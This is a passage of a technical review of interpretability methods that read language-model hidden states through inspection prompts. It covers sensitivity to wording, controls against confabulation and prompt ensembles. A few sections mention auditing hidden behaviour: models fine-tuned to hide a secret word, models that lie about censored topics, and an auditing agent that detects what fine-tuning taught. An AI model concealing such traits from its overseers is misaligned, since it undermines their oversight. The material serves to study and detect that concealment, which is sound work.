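The same cancellation can happen among the vectors within one comparison. Suppose the original prompt is right for 100 of 1,000 vectors and a paraphrase is right for 86, a fall of 1.4 points. The paraphrase may have lost 14 of the original right answers and gained none, in which case the result changed for 1.4% of the vectors. Or it may have lost all 100 and got 86 different ones right, in which case the result changed for 18.6%.

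### Paraphrases that ask for something else

Some of the paraphrases differ slightly in meaning from the original. "The birthplace of x", the prompt with the 60% fall, no longer limits the answer to a country. A model could reasonably give Valencia as the birthplace of paella, which would be marked wrong if the listed answer is "Spain". The original prompt is worded awkwardly in the table, and Li and colleagues quote it elsewhere as "The country of origin for x". If they used that version, the paraphrase also removed the word "country".

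Other tasks have similar problems. "The company which developed x" becomes "The creator of x", which might lead the model to name an inventor. "The legal tender of x" could refer to a particular coin or note. Small changes in wording like these can alter the answer, but that doesn't show that the decoding is unstable, because a different question should sometimes get a different answer.

Eight of the 24 paraphrases also move the placeholder. In "The official currency of x", x is grammatically the thing that has a currency. In "What is the official currency? x", the question is complete without x and doesn't mention a country. The vector comes where an answer would normally begin, so the model might treat it as the answer or as the start of another sentence. "What is the official currency of x?" would keep the link between the currency and the country, but it would add a question mark after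 the placeholder. Since these eight prompts change both the words and the structure, their scores should be separate from those of the other 16.

### One coin, five answers

Li and colleagues show all the outputs for one source text, "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin." The correct currency is the New Zealand dollar.

| Inspection prompt | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| The official currency of x | The dirham of the United Arab Emirates | New Zealand fifty-cent coin |
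| The monetary unit of x | The peso, then the US dollar | New Zealand dollar |
| The legal tender of x | A multiple-choice question about which country has the most attractive design | New Zealand fifty-cent coin |
| The national currency of x | The peso, then the Central Bank of the Philippines | Fifty-cent coin |
| What is the official currency? x | The Dominican peso | New Zealand dollar |

None of the five Patchscopes answers mentions New Zealand. Four are about money, but so are the prompts, so this need not come from the vector. The vector may also have contained little about the country. Li and colleagues patch the state of the last token, which in this text comes after "coin", and attention would have had to carry "New Zealand" that far. If so, the model may have continued each phrase with a likely currency. Even so, someone who tried only the first prompt would have a confident answer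 about the United Arab Emirates and no sign that anything was wrong.

The LIT answers vary less. They consistently identify the coin or its country, and the wording determines whether the model names the coin or the currency. Two of the paraphrases also correct a mistake in the original prompt's answer. This sensitivity is much milder because a researcher can still tell from the five answers together what the source text was about. However, LIT had the vectors for "New Zealand" itself, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to training.

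Accuracy alone would miss most of the changes in the Patchscopes answers. Changing from dirhams to Dominican pesos doesn't affect the score because both are wrong. The one change that might affect the score would do so misleadingly. Li and colleagues give "dollar" as the answer for the United States, and if their answer for New Zealand is also just "dollar", the second prompt's answer would be scored as correct for mentioning the US dollar.

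### Wording and vector length

The answer to a question-style prompt can also depend on the noun used, such as "word", because it indicates what kind of thing the vector stands for. Nguyen changed this noun in the "meaning" prompt that Kharlapenko and colleagues used for SAE features of Gemma 2B. For a feature related to "mission", replacing "word" with "concept" or "number" gave slightly different explanations when the vector was long. Adding "Explain", "refers to" or "means" to a short prompt gave poor results with long vectors.

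As with the placeholder "X", the prompt seemed to matter more when the vector was long. The three nouns are not synonyms, though, so it is reasonable for a model to describe a quantity when the prompt asks for the meaning of a number.

Nguyen then shortened the prompt to reduce the influence of its other words, and posted six outputs from each version for the feature that responds to "Char". All six outputs from the full "meaning" prompt described an amount, quantity or value, compared with one from the prompt containing only "X" in quotation marks. The others from the shortened prompt included a letter of the alphabet, a type of jewellery and "a thing, object, or idea". Two of them mentioned "char" or "charm" together with letters, which is closer to what the feature detects. Nguyen concluded that removing context made the model quote the token slightly more often. The outputs support only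 the weaker claim that the wording changed the subject of the answers and that a few of the new answers were better.

Longer prompts sometimes work better than short ones, but a wording that works for one feature may fail for another. Nguyen's longest prompt, which included texts that activate the feature, worked very well for "compile" and "char" but failed for a feature that responds to pairs of names. A very short prompt with the unknown-word token did better on that feature and produced descriptions of relationships. Testing prompts on a few hand-picked features is therefore not enough to choose one for thousands.

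Researchers have studied vector length more than wording. Pepper and colleagues call untrained methods unreliable because these methods are sensitive to settings, and note that a small change in length can produce a fluent explanation with no basis in the vector. They tried six lengths for each vector but used the same template, so their scores for the untrained prompt apply to only one wording.

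### Larger changes to the prompt

Replacing a question with an unfinished text can have a larger effect than replacing a word. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) tests untrained decoding on Qwen3-4B-Instruct by averaging a document's hidden states at one layer and patching the result into an inspection prompt. One prompt began "Document: ?" and asked for the specific topic in one sentence. The model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt instead introduced a scientific abstract for the model to continue, the output contained some information about the topic.

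The question alone would have suggested that the vector contained nothing readable. The continuation prompt recovered some information, so better wording can recover what another prompt misses, but the output was still too inaccurate to rely on. With the best settings, source layer 15 and eight placeholders, the researchers correctly matched 6% of outputs to their sources among 100 abstracts from the same subfield, compared with 1% by chance. A fifth of the outputs collapsed into repetition.

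Training a decoding model on questions doesn't remove the problem. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, used a decoding model of the kind described in *Activation Oracles*. The inspected model, Qwen3-8B, had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and often recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Jo took vectors at layer 18 from tokens that included the recommendation itself, so the decoding model should have found it easy to answer "walk". Only the question changed:

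| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| What answer is this model going to give? | 2 of 16 |
| What is the model recommending? | 7 of 16 |
| Is the model going to say walk or drive? | 11 of 16 |

The third question names the two options, so it is a forced choice rather than a paraphrase of the others. Guessing evenly would give about 8 out of 16. But the decoding model answered "drive" for 19 of 23 vectors from unrelated texts, so its 11 answers of "walk" are more informative than they would be if it guessed evenly. The first two questions are closer in meaning, but with only 16 cases, the difference between their scores could be due to chance.

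A prompt that works well on one model can also make another model perform worse. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's hidden states during the first turn of a conversation. They then removed it and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. This differs from patching a placeholder, but the model still has to report on a vector without being trained to do so. They tested 24 prompts, combining four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of background text. Across these prompts, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct ranged from 50.1% (chance level) to 84%.

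The best result came from a vague question preceded by meaningless filler text. When the question described the intervention correctly, adding a document that explained how models might detect such changes raised Qwen's accuracy from 50.1% to about 70%. The same document lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. These prompts differ far more than paraphrases do, so the results can't be used to estimate the effect of swapping in a synonym. They are still a good reason to retest a borrowed prompt on each new model.

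Some changes matter less. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that the choice of random tokens in an identity prompt made little difference in a test where every prompt expressed the same copying rule. A cloze or question-style prompt has to convey the task through the meaning of its words, so rewording it can affect the answer in more ways.

### Measuring sensitivity to wording

A test of wording should use the same vectors for every inspection prompt and keep the target layer, placeholder, vector length and output length fixed. The source prompt must stay the same too, because changing it changes the vector. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, the source text listed a person's attributes and ended in "Their name is". Without those last words, decoding the name failed completely.

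Random sampling can also make two outputs differ. The researcher can avoid this by having the model always choose the most likely token, or can run each prompt several times and check whether answers to different prompts vary more than repeated answers to the same prompt.

If the correct answers are known, the simplest measure is the accuracy of each prompt. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), a study of ordinary instructions, summarises such scores with the mean, the worst score and the spread:

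spread = accuracy of the best prompt − accuracy of the worst prompt

If five prompts score 12%, 11%, 10%, 9% and 3%, the mean is 9%, the worst score is 3% and the spread is 9 points. A reader given only the mean couldn't tell that one prompt did much worse than the rest.

Even equally good prompts will get different scores by chance, and the gap between the best and worst tends to grow with the number of prompts. With 100 vectors and a true accuracy of 10%, each score has a standard error of 3 points. If the errors were independent, the best and worst of five equally good prompts would differ by about 7 points. Testing every prompt on the same vectors usually reduces this gap, but a spread of a few points on a small test set is still weak evidence that rewording matters.

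To find changes that cancel out, the researcher can compare two prompts vector by vector. Let b be the number of vectors that only the original prompt gets right, c the number that only the paraphrase gets right, and n the total:

net change in accuracy = (c − b) / n

share of vectors whose result changes = (b + c) / n

Reporting b and c separately gives both figures. McNemar's test uses the same two counts to check whether the net change is larger than chance would explain. Li and colleagues use this test to compare methods elsewhere in their paper.

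Often nobody knows the correct answer, so the researcher can only measure how well the answers agree. The tests of prompt wording in *Doc2LoRA* are a useful template, although they apply to a trained method that stores documents as small changes to a model's weights. The researchers wrote eight equivalent prompts for naming the scientific field of a group of papers, and eight for describing an idea that combines two papers. They scored the similarity of the answers, with a maximum of 1, by comparing their sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text.

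| Measure | Field names | Combined ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of prompts with identical answers | 51% | 0% |
| Mean similarity: same item, different prompts | 0.787 | 0.705 |
| Mean similarity: different items, same prompt | 0.463 | 0.244 |

Counting exact matches works for short labels but not for descriptions, which were never identical even when their content was similar. It can also make short labels look less stable than they are. Eight prompts form 28 pairs, so if six prompts give the same label and the other two each give a unique one, only 15 pairs match, or 54%.

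The last row of the table is a baseline that shows how similar two answers are when only the prompt is the same. Agreement between prompts, such as a similarity of 0.787, is informative only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline. For example, an inspection prompt about currencies and its paraphrases might all produce "dollar" for almost every vector. The agreement between prompts would then be nearly perfect, but answers about different countries would be just as similar to each other.

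Jo recommends testing each wording on a case with a known answer before interpreting a failure. In the car wash experiment, the open question missed an answer that was in the source text, so a "no answer" from the same question elsewhere would have meant very little. A similar check for an untrained inspection prompt could use vectors from words or entities that the decoding model can already describe, with the same source and target layers as the planned experiment.

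## How can one tell whether the answer came from the vector or from the prompt?

A decoded answer can be correct, and stay correct under several paraphrases, even if the vector contributed little to it. The possible sources of the answer are the vector, the decoding model's own knowledge, and the words of the prompt, and each has its own control. The prompt is a possible source because, for example, "dollar" is a likely continuation of any phrase about currencies.

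| Possible source | Control |
|---|---|
| The words of the inspection prompt | Run the same prompt without the vector, or with an unrelated one |
| The decoding model's knowledge | Give the model the source text instead of the vector, or ask about facts it has never seen |
| The vector | Change only the vector and check whether the answer changes to match |

### Running the prompt without the vector

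The simplest control is the unpatched baseline, which runs the same inspection prompt on the decoding model but keeps the placeholder's original state. If "dollar" still appears, the patched answer is no evidence about the vector.

Even a trained decoding model may not need the vector to answer. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* applied decoders of the kind described in *Activation Oracles* to Qwen3 models, and one experiment covered politically sensitive topics that Chinese models lie about. The decoder's answers were as good or better without any vector. The decoder was itself trained from a Qwen model, so its weights already contained the censored facts.

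An unpatched placeholder still has a meaning, though. The model may describe "x" as a variable, and almost any vector that resembles a word would change that answer, so an unrelated vector is a stricter comparison. In another experiment from the same study, the decoder had to predict the number Qwen was about to give as its answer to an arithmetic problem. In all four posted examples, the output included "the number 10". Any one of these outputs alone would have looked like a reading of the vector, but the true answers ranged from −8,369 to 2,408.

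Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, turn this kind of comparison into a score. They study natural language autoencoders, in which one trained model describes a vector and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description. A judge model then answers a question about the source text, once from the matching description and once from the description of a closely related text. If y is the correct answer, the score is

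log [ P(y | matching description) / P(y | mismatched description) ]

If the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 with the matching description and 0.2 with the other, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. One example pairs "Alice lent Bob a book" with "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentions only the loan of a book scores zero on who lent it, because it fits both texts equally well. For an inspection prompt, the comparison vector should likewise come from a text on the same topic, so that naming the topic does not raise the score.

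### Scoring each word of the answer

To separate what comes from the vector from the model's own continuation of it, Chen and colleagues calculate a relevancy score for each token t_i of the answer:

relevancy = P(t_i | prompt, earlier answer tokens, vector) − P(t_i | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

Both probabilities use the same earlier tokens, so only the patch differs. Here is how the score might look for their imagined answer about Mount Everest, with invented probabilities and each word treated as one token:

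| Word | With the vector | Without it | Relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Everest | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| is | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| a | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| popular | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| tourist | 0.40 | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| attraction | 0.75 | 0.76 | −0.01 |

The vector explains why the model writes "Mount Everest". Once that name is in the text, the model is about as likely to mention tourists without the vector as with it.

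A vector can contain the relevant information and still get a low relevancy score. Even if the vector represents tourism, it can hardly raise the probability of "attraction" when the earlier words have already made that word very likely. Because the score is a difference between two probabilities, it also hides large relative changes in unlikely words. If the vector raises a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.05, the score is only 0.049, although the word has become 50 times more likely. Reporting the ratio of the two probabilities as well avoids this problem.

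A more serious limitation is that a high score doesn't show whether the answer was in the vector or came from the decoding model's own knowledge. Suppose the vector represents only the United States. Given the prompt "The official currency of x", the model can use that country to recall "dollar" itself. "Dollar" would still score highly, because without the vector the model has no country to look up.

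### Prompts that suggest a wrong answer

The prompt's influence is easiest to see when its words are misleading. Li and colleagues inserted a wrong answer into their cloze tasks, either tentatively ("I think the official currency is the forint, but I'm not sure") or emphatically ("The official currency must be the shekel"). They drew each wrong answer at random from the task's possible labels and used vectors from source layer 15.

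Accuracy fell further than with the neutral paraphrases, especially for LIT, the method with a trained decoder. It fell much less for Patchscopes, which had few correct answers to begin with. For the New Zealand coin from the paraphrase test, LIT answered "actually the New Zealand dollar, not the Forint" when the suggestion was tentative, but answered that the currency was "indeed the Shekel" when the suggestion was emphatic. Patchscopes gave wrong answers about Saudi Arabia and the CFA franc, which did not visibly follow either suggestion.

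Li and colleagues observed that the decoding model was more likely to reject a wrong suggestion about a common entity, such as the United States, than about a less common one, such as Ukraine, but they don't give rates. The difference may reflect the model's knowledge more than the strength of the vector, since a model that strongly associates the United States with the dollar would tend to reject the forint. Rejecting a wrong suggestion is therefore weak evidence that the answer came from the vector.

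Part of the fall in accuracy may be unrelated to the suggestion. The leading prompts for currencies extend the paraphrase "What is the official currency? x", which already separates the placeholder from the question, so that paraphrase is a fairer baseline than the original prompt. Counting how often the model repeats the suggested answer would also help, because lower accuracy alone doesn't show that the suggestion caused the errors.

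### Giving the model the text instead of the vector

To test for the decoding model's knowledge, Li and colleagues removed the vectors and gave the same model the source text followed by the inspection prompt. These are the average accuracies over the six cloze tasks, with source layers 1 to 15 for the two methods that use vectors:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Ministral 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
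| Source text and prompt, no vector | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

On Llama, LIT scored higher than the text-only model on athletes' positions (66% against 59%) and sports (84% against 76%), but lower on the origin of foods (45% against 58%). LIT's gains may come from its training to answer concisely, since an answer had to appear within 20 tokens and the text-only model tended to be wordy. The Patchscopes average is also less certain than it appears in the table, because it rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran their released code one job at a time instead of in parallel. The new average is still below the text-only result, although Patchscopes now led on athletes' sports, with 86%.

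The comparison is unfair to Patchscopes, which gets one vector while the text-only model gets the whole passage. A lower score therefore doesn't show that Patchscopes failed to decode its vector. The benchmark is flawed because a model can answer its questions from the text and general knowledge, so a high score can't show that a method revealed anything more about the inspected model.

A vector can contain enough of the source text for a model to reconstruct some of it, a problem known as text inversion. Li and colleagues trained separate models to reconstruct the text from vectors at layer 15. When given the vectors of all the tokens, the models reproduced the text nearly word for word. When given a single vector, they kept the structure but lost the details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

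A Llama model trained to answer questions about text correctly identified 42% of the currencies and 33% of the food origins when given only imperfect texts reconstructed from single vectors. Patchscopes scored 11% and 9% with the same source layer and a single target layer. Much of what a decoder reports could therefore be a guess based on a rough copy of the source text.

### Facts that the decoding model has never seen

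A stricter test needs facts that only the inspected model has learned. PersonaQA, the dataset of made-up people, was designed to provide them. Li and colleagues trained a base Llama 3.1 8B on biographies and interviews of 72 people, with about 500 texts per person. The dataset has an original version, where the facts fit names such as Mohammad Aziz, a shuffled version, and an invented version whose names and facts don't exist elsewhere. In the invented version, for example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes Zephyrball.

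The source prompt was only "My name is" and the name, and the inspection prompts were phrases such as "The country of origin for x". These are the results for three of the six attributes:

| Version | Method | Country | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Text only | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| | Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| | LIT | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled | Text only | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
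| | Patchscopes | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| | LIT | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Invented | All three | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When LIT is used to read what the inspected model has learned about people's countries, its decoder mostly guesses the country from the name. Li and colleagues tested LIT on vectors from a model trained on shuffled facts. Its answers about countries matched the original facts 94% of the time, but matched the shuffled facts that the model had learned only 3% of the time. On the original version, LIT looks accurate because guesses from the name usually match what the model has learned.

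Patchscopes still got about a quarter of the shuffled sports and games right, but an answer from any target layer counted, so it had many attempts. A text-only model with a similar number of attempts scored 19% on both.

The guesses about countries may have come from the vector as well as the decoding model, because the inspected model already associated "Mohammad Aziz" with certain countries before it saw the biographies. The invented version avoids this problem. The inspected model could complete sentences about the invented people with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute, but neither decoding method recovered any of the facts.

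That zero has more than one possible explanation. A model that can complete "Gravos Brixuna is from" may not retrieve the country while reading "My name is Gravos Brixuna", so the fact may be in its weights but not in the vector. The decoding model would also have to produce a word it had never seen, such as "Zephyrball". In a larger invented dataset with at most ten values per attribute, a trained probe identified 18% to 38% of the facts from the vectors, which suggests that the vectors contained a little information about them.

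*Activation Oracles* partly answers these results. The researchers rebuilt the shuffled version with 100 people and used decoders trained only on vectors from the models before they learned the biographies. Decoder training raised accuracy on three open models from about 5% to about 14%, and a decoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The inspected models' own knowledge was also fragile, since they answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but were close to chance on yes/no questions about the same facts.

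### Keeping the text fixed and changing the vector

If the inspection prompt, the decoding model and the source tokens all stay the same, any systematic change in the answer must come from the vector. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies this test to fine-tuned copies of one model, each trained to give hints about its own secret word but never say it. Three copies processed the same text, and the same verbalizer, trained only on the original model, decoded their vectors. It gave three different answers, which text inversion can't explain.

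Secret words may be an unusually easy target, because narrow fine-tuning can shift a model's hidden states in the same direction across many texts. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested a more natural contrast. Qwen3 32B received either a complete maths problem or one with a necessary detail missing. The researchers took vectors from 54 short, neutral phrases in its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and forced the same phrases into the runs on the incomplete problems. The decoder had to classify each problem as complete or incomplete. It gave both problems the same classification in 53 of the 54 pairs and never identified the missing detail.

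The decoder seems to have relied mostly on the words of the phrase. However, the vectors may have contained little about the missing detail, and a probe on the same vectors would help decide between these explanations.

The same design works for an untrained inspection prompt. A researcher could write two stories that end in "wooden door", one in which the player has opened the door and one in which it is still closed, and ask for the door's state. If the answers match the stories across many such pairs, neither the prompt nor a general tendency to call doors open or closed can explain them.

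### Asking what is there instead of asking for a fact

These results favour inspection prompts that require little outside knowledge. "The official currency of x" can only be completed with a currency, so if the vector represents just a country, the model has to supply the currency from its own knowledge. An identity or repetition prompt may produce "United States" instead, and the researcher can then look up the currency without attributing it to the vector. This is an inference from the controls above, since Li and colleagues didn't compare the two kinds of prompt on PersonaQA.

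Such prompts reduce the model's contribution but don't remove it. In the identity-prompt example, the layers above the patch may still have turned the vector for "CEO" into "Jeff Bezos".

Zhao and colleagues' method, AVPO, completely separates decoding the vector from answering the question. It trains one model to reconstruct the source text from a vector, and a separate model without that training answers questions from the reconstruction. Anyone can then check whether the reconstruction supports the answer. The disadvantage is that training a model to reproduce the source text doesn't teach it to report what the inspected model inferred beyond that text.

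### Can a model read its own vectors better than another model can?

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues trained several models to explain vectors from Llama 3.1 8B and scored each explanation by how well it predicted where the vector's direction was active. For ordinary hidden states, a trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.7, Qwen3-8B 21.1 and Llama 3.1 70B at most 33.8. This advantage, which they call privileged access, suggests that decoders do more than combine the source text with general knowledge, because a stronger model should otherwise read the vectors at least as well as Llama 3.1 8B does.

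Some of the advantage comes from format. The 70B model scored 12.6 when the mapping between the two models' vectors started random, and 33.8 when the researchers first trained the mapping to align them. On SAE features, alignment eliminated the gap.

Another of their experiments included a version of the unpatched baseline. The explainer received the patched vector as part of its input and had to predict how the patch would change a model's output.

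| Inspected model | Same model explains | Same model, no vector | Other model explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 59.9% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 45.2% | 41.7% |

Each model was better at predicting its own behaviour, but removing the vector lowered performance by only three or four points. The matching model without the vector still beat the other model with it. Most of the advantage in this task therefore seems to come from the explainer's similarity to the inspected model, including what both have learned, and less from the vector.

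Zhao and colleagues found that small reconstruction models built from a different model than the one inspected did better than question-answering decoders that matched the inspected model. A matching decoder therefore does not always have the advantage. Recovering the source text may depend less on privileged access than predicting a model's behaviour does.

All these explainers were specially trained. Without that training, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B exactly predicted the effect of a patch in only 5% and 3% of cases. This is another reason not to treat one failed prompt as evidence that the information is absent.

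### Signs of a failed reading

Some failures are visible in the text. The copied "repeat" and the contradictory definitions that Kharlapenko and colleagues saw suggest that the vector had little effect. A generic definition can be another sign of failure, since it would fit almost any word.

Generic answers are common in trained decoders too. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a judge model classed 49.4% of the answers as vague. "The model is uncertain about its calculations" is true of so many maths problems that it reveals very little about any one of them. Specific answers can be worse, as when the decoder mentioned "the number of eggs laid by the first and second hens" for a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan.

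Correct and invented content can also appear in the same answer. Lek and colleagues tested four publicly released verbalizers and found that a judge could use their descriptions to classify the source texts with 79% to 86% accuracy. Yet the source texts contradicted or didn't support 76% to 93% of the individual claims in the descriptions. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These three conflicting names are more likely to be guesses, although an unsupported claim could in principle describe something the model worked out internally.

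Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried to detect failures from the decoding model's internal state. They measured **self-similarity**, the cosine similarity between the SAE feature's direction and the last prompt token's hidden state at layer 16. If the model has picked up the feature, some trace of it should be present at that token. In Gemma 2B, successful explanations generally had a self-similarity above about 0.01, but the threshold depends on the layer. Self-similarity also keeps rising as the vector is scaled up, even after the explanations have become generic.

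**Entropy** measures how uncertain the model is about the first token of its answer:

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and about 1.4 if four tokens are equally likely. As the vector gets longer, entropy often dips near the length that gives the best explanation, then rises as the answers become generic. However, it is usually lowest for very short vectors, and sometimes for a vector of length zero, which contains no information, so the model's confidence then comes from the prompt alone.

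Combining the two measures helped choose a vector length. The three explanations with the best combined score agreed with the existing label for about 54% of features, compared with 51% for the full set of 32. Self-similarity still missed some failures and flagged some successes. It was low for a feature that both prompts partly explained. It was high for the "Sara" and "trace" feature, which neither prompt could explain, so a vector can clearly affect the decoding model and still produce the wrong words.

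## Do several prompts together give a steadier answer?

A single inspection prompt can distort a reading through its demonstrations, wording or placeholder. Researchers sometimes try to cancel these effects with a prompt ensemble, applying several prompts to the same vector and combining the outputs. How much this helps depends on what they combine and how. Some common rules for combining outputs raise the score without making the reading more reliable.

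### What gets combined, and by which rule

Besides the prompt, a researcher can vary the target layer, the length of the vector, or the random choices in sampling. Each addresses a different source of noise. Ten samples from one prompt show how much the answer depends on those random choices, but if the prompt pushes the model towards "dollar", it does so in all ten.

One can also average over vectors. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) used one identity prompt to read two groups of features from a reasoning model, and averaged the next-token probabilities within each group. In one group, the average favoured "Wait" and related tokens. Averaging reduces the influence of any one unusual feature, but a bias from the prompt would remain because every reading used the same prompt.

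The rules for combining outputs treat errors differently:

| Rule | How it works | If one prompt adds a wrong word | If one prompt misses the right word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Take the mean probability of each word | The wrong word loses weight | The right word loses weight |
| Vote | Choose the most common answer | The others can outvote it | The right word can still win |
| Intersection | Keep words that are on every prompt's list | The wrong word drops out | The right word drops out too |
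| "Any correct" | Count a success if any output contains the known answer | No effect | No effect |

### How much averaging can help

Suppose several prompts ask whether a door is open, and the reading is the probability that the model gives to "open". Across many vectors, each prompt's error has a standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two prompts have a correlation ρ. The error of the average of n prompts then has the variance

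[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With σ = 0.10, the standard deviation of the average is:

| Number of prompts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.097 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.079 | 0.096 |
| 8 | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.096 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.071 | 0.095 |

The errors of real prompts are probably correlated, because the prompts share a vector, a decoding model and usually a target layer and a placeholder. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, four prompts reduce the standard deviation only to about 0.079, and adding more prompts cannot bring it below 0.071.

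Averaging several prompts makes the answer steadier but improves its accuracy less, so an ensemble can look much more reliable than it is. At ρ = 0.5, half of the variance comes from errors that all the prompts share, and the other half is specific to each prompt. Replacing one prompt with another changes only the specific half, so the reading of a given vector varies with a standard deviation of 0.071. Averaging four prompts halves this to 0.035 but reduces the total error by only about a fifth.

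Using several prompts together doesn't reduce a bias they all share. If every prompt overestimates "open" by 0.15, the typical error, including the bias, is 0.18 for one prompt and 0.17 for four.

Voting has a similar weakness. If three prompts choose between two options, their errors are independent, and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 35% of the time, so it makes a poor reading worse. With open answers, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong answers are scattered, but the wrong answers may agree. When Li and colleagues used five phrasings to ask Patchscopes for the currency of the New Zealand coin, three of the answers mentioned a peso, so a vote would have chosen "peso".

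### Keeping only what three prompts agree on

The clearest use of a prompt ensemble on patched vectors is in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). They wanted to find out what a model had learned in fine-tuning, using only its hidden states on unrelated text. The method has five steps.

1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 web texts. At the middle layer, subtract one model's hidden state from the other's, and average the differences separately for each of the first five token positions.
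2. Rescale each average difference to the typical length of a hidden state at that layer, then multiply it by 30 different factors from 0.5 to 200.
3. Patch each version into three identity prompts with different demonstrations: man, 1135 and hello; bear, 42 and blue; and 921, target and anna. Keep only the tokens that rank in the top 16,384 for all three prompts.
4. Have a language model, GPT-5 mini, choose the factor that gives the largest set of tokens with related meanings.
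5. Take the top 20 tokens and have GPT-5 mini, which now knows the topic of the fine-tuning, mark the relevant ones. Repeat this three times with the tokens in a different order, and count a token only if it is marked as relevant every time.

The third step is there because Minder and colleagues noticed that the demonstration tokens significantly influenced the output and often appeared in it. "Hello" may rank highly after a prompt that contains "hello", but it is less likely to after the other two. A token that the vector itself promotes should rank highly after all three.

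The threshold of 16,384 is loose, since it covers almost 13% of Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If the three rankings were unrelated, about 270 tokens would pass the filter by chance. In practice, common words probably rank fairly high after any prompt, so a demonstration token like "blue" could still pass. The description of the filter also leaves out how the remaining tokens are ranked. If they are ranked by average probability, a token with a very high probability after one prompt could still come near the top.

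The filter can't remove anything that the three prompts share. In the paper's example of a Qwen model that had learned to love cats, the top token is the arrow from the shared prompt format, with a probability of 0.953. "Cat" is fifth, "tiger" ninth and "kitty" tenth. None of the demonstrations mentions an animal related to cats, so these words probably come from the vector. With the commonly used identity prompt, which begins "cat->cat", it would have been hard to tell whether "cat" came from the vector or the prompt.

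Minder and colleagues also mention that adding an arrow after the final question mark makes the model predict "?" almost every time. This may be placeholder contamination. Three prompts with that ending would almost always agree, but their answer would give no information about the vector.

They tested the whole method on 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant at the best of the five positions, depending on the original model and the type of fine-tuning. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Decoding ordinary hidden states in the same way produced far fewer relevant tokens, so the topic came from the difference between each fine-tuned model and its original.

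These results show that the method works, but not how much using three prompts helps. The paper's additional experiments vary the layer, the training data and the grading models, but none compares the intersection with a single prompt. Its most striking result doesn't isolate the benefit of using three prompts either. An AI agent with these readings identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, while an agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. But the first agent also had logit lens results and sample texts from models whose hidden states had been shifted in the direction of the difference.

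Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that identity prompts with different random tokens gave fairly stable scores. This seems to contradict the influence of the demonstrations, but the two tests measured different things. Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched in ordinary hidden states and averaged scores based on the top token over many texts. Minder and colleagues patched in differences between hidden states, sometimes at many times the normal length, and looked at 20 tokens. A difference vector is an unusual input, so the prompt may influence the result more, and lower-ranked tokens are probably easier to displace. An average score can also stay the same while the individual answers change.

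### When one correct output is enough

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used "any correct" scoring in their cloze tests. They patched each vector into every target layer in turn and counted a success if the answer appeared in any of the outputs. Li and colleagues adopted the rule for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Applying the rule requires already knowing the answer, so unlike an ensemble, a researcher can't use it to decide which of 32 different outputs to believe.

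It also rewards guessing. If each output has a probability p of containing the answer by luck, and the outputs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n outputs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Guess rate per output | 8 outputs | 32 outputs | 120 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 28% | 70% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 57% | 97% | Almost 100% |

The last column matches the number of attempts per source layer that Biran and colleagues allowed for a 40-layer model.

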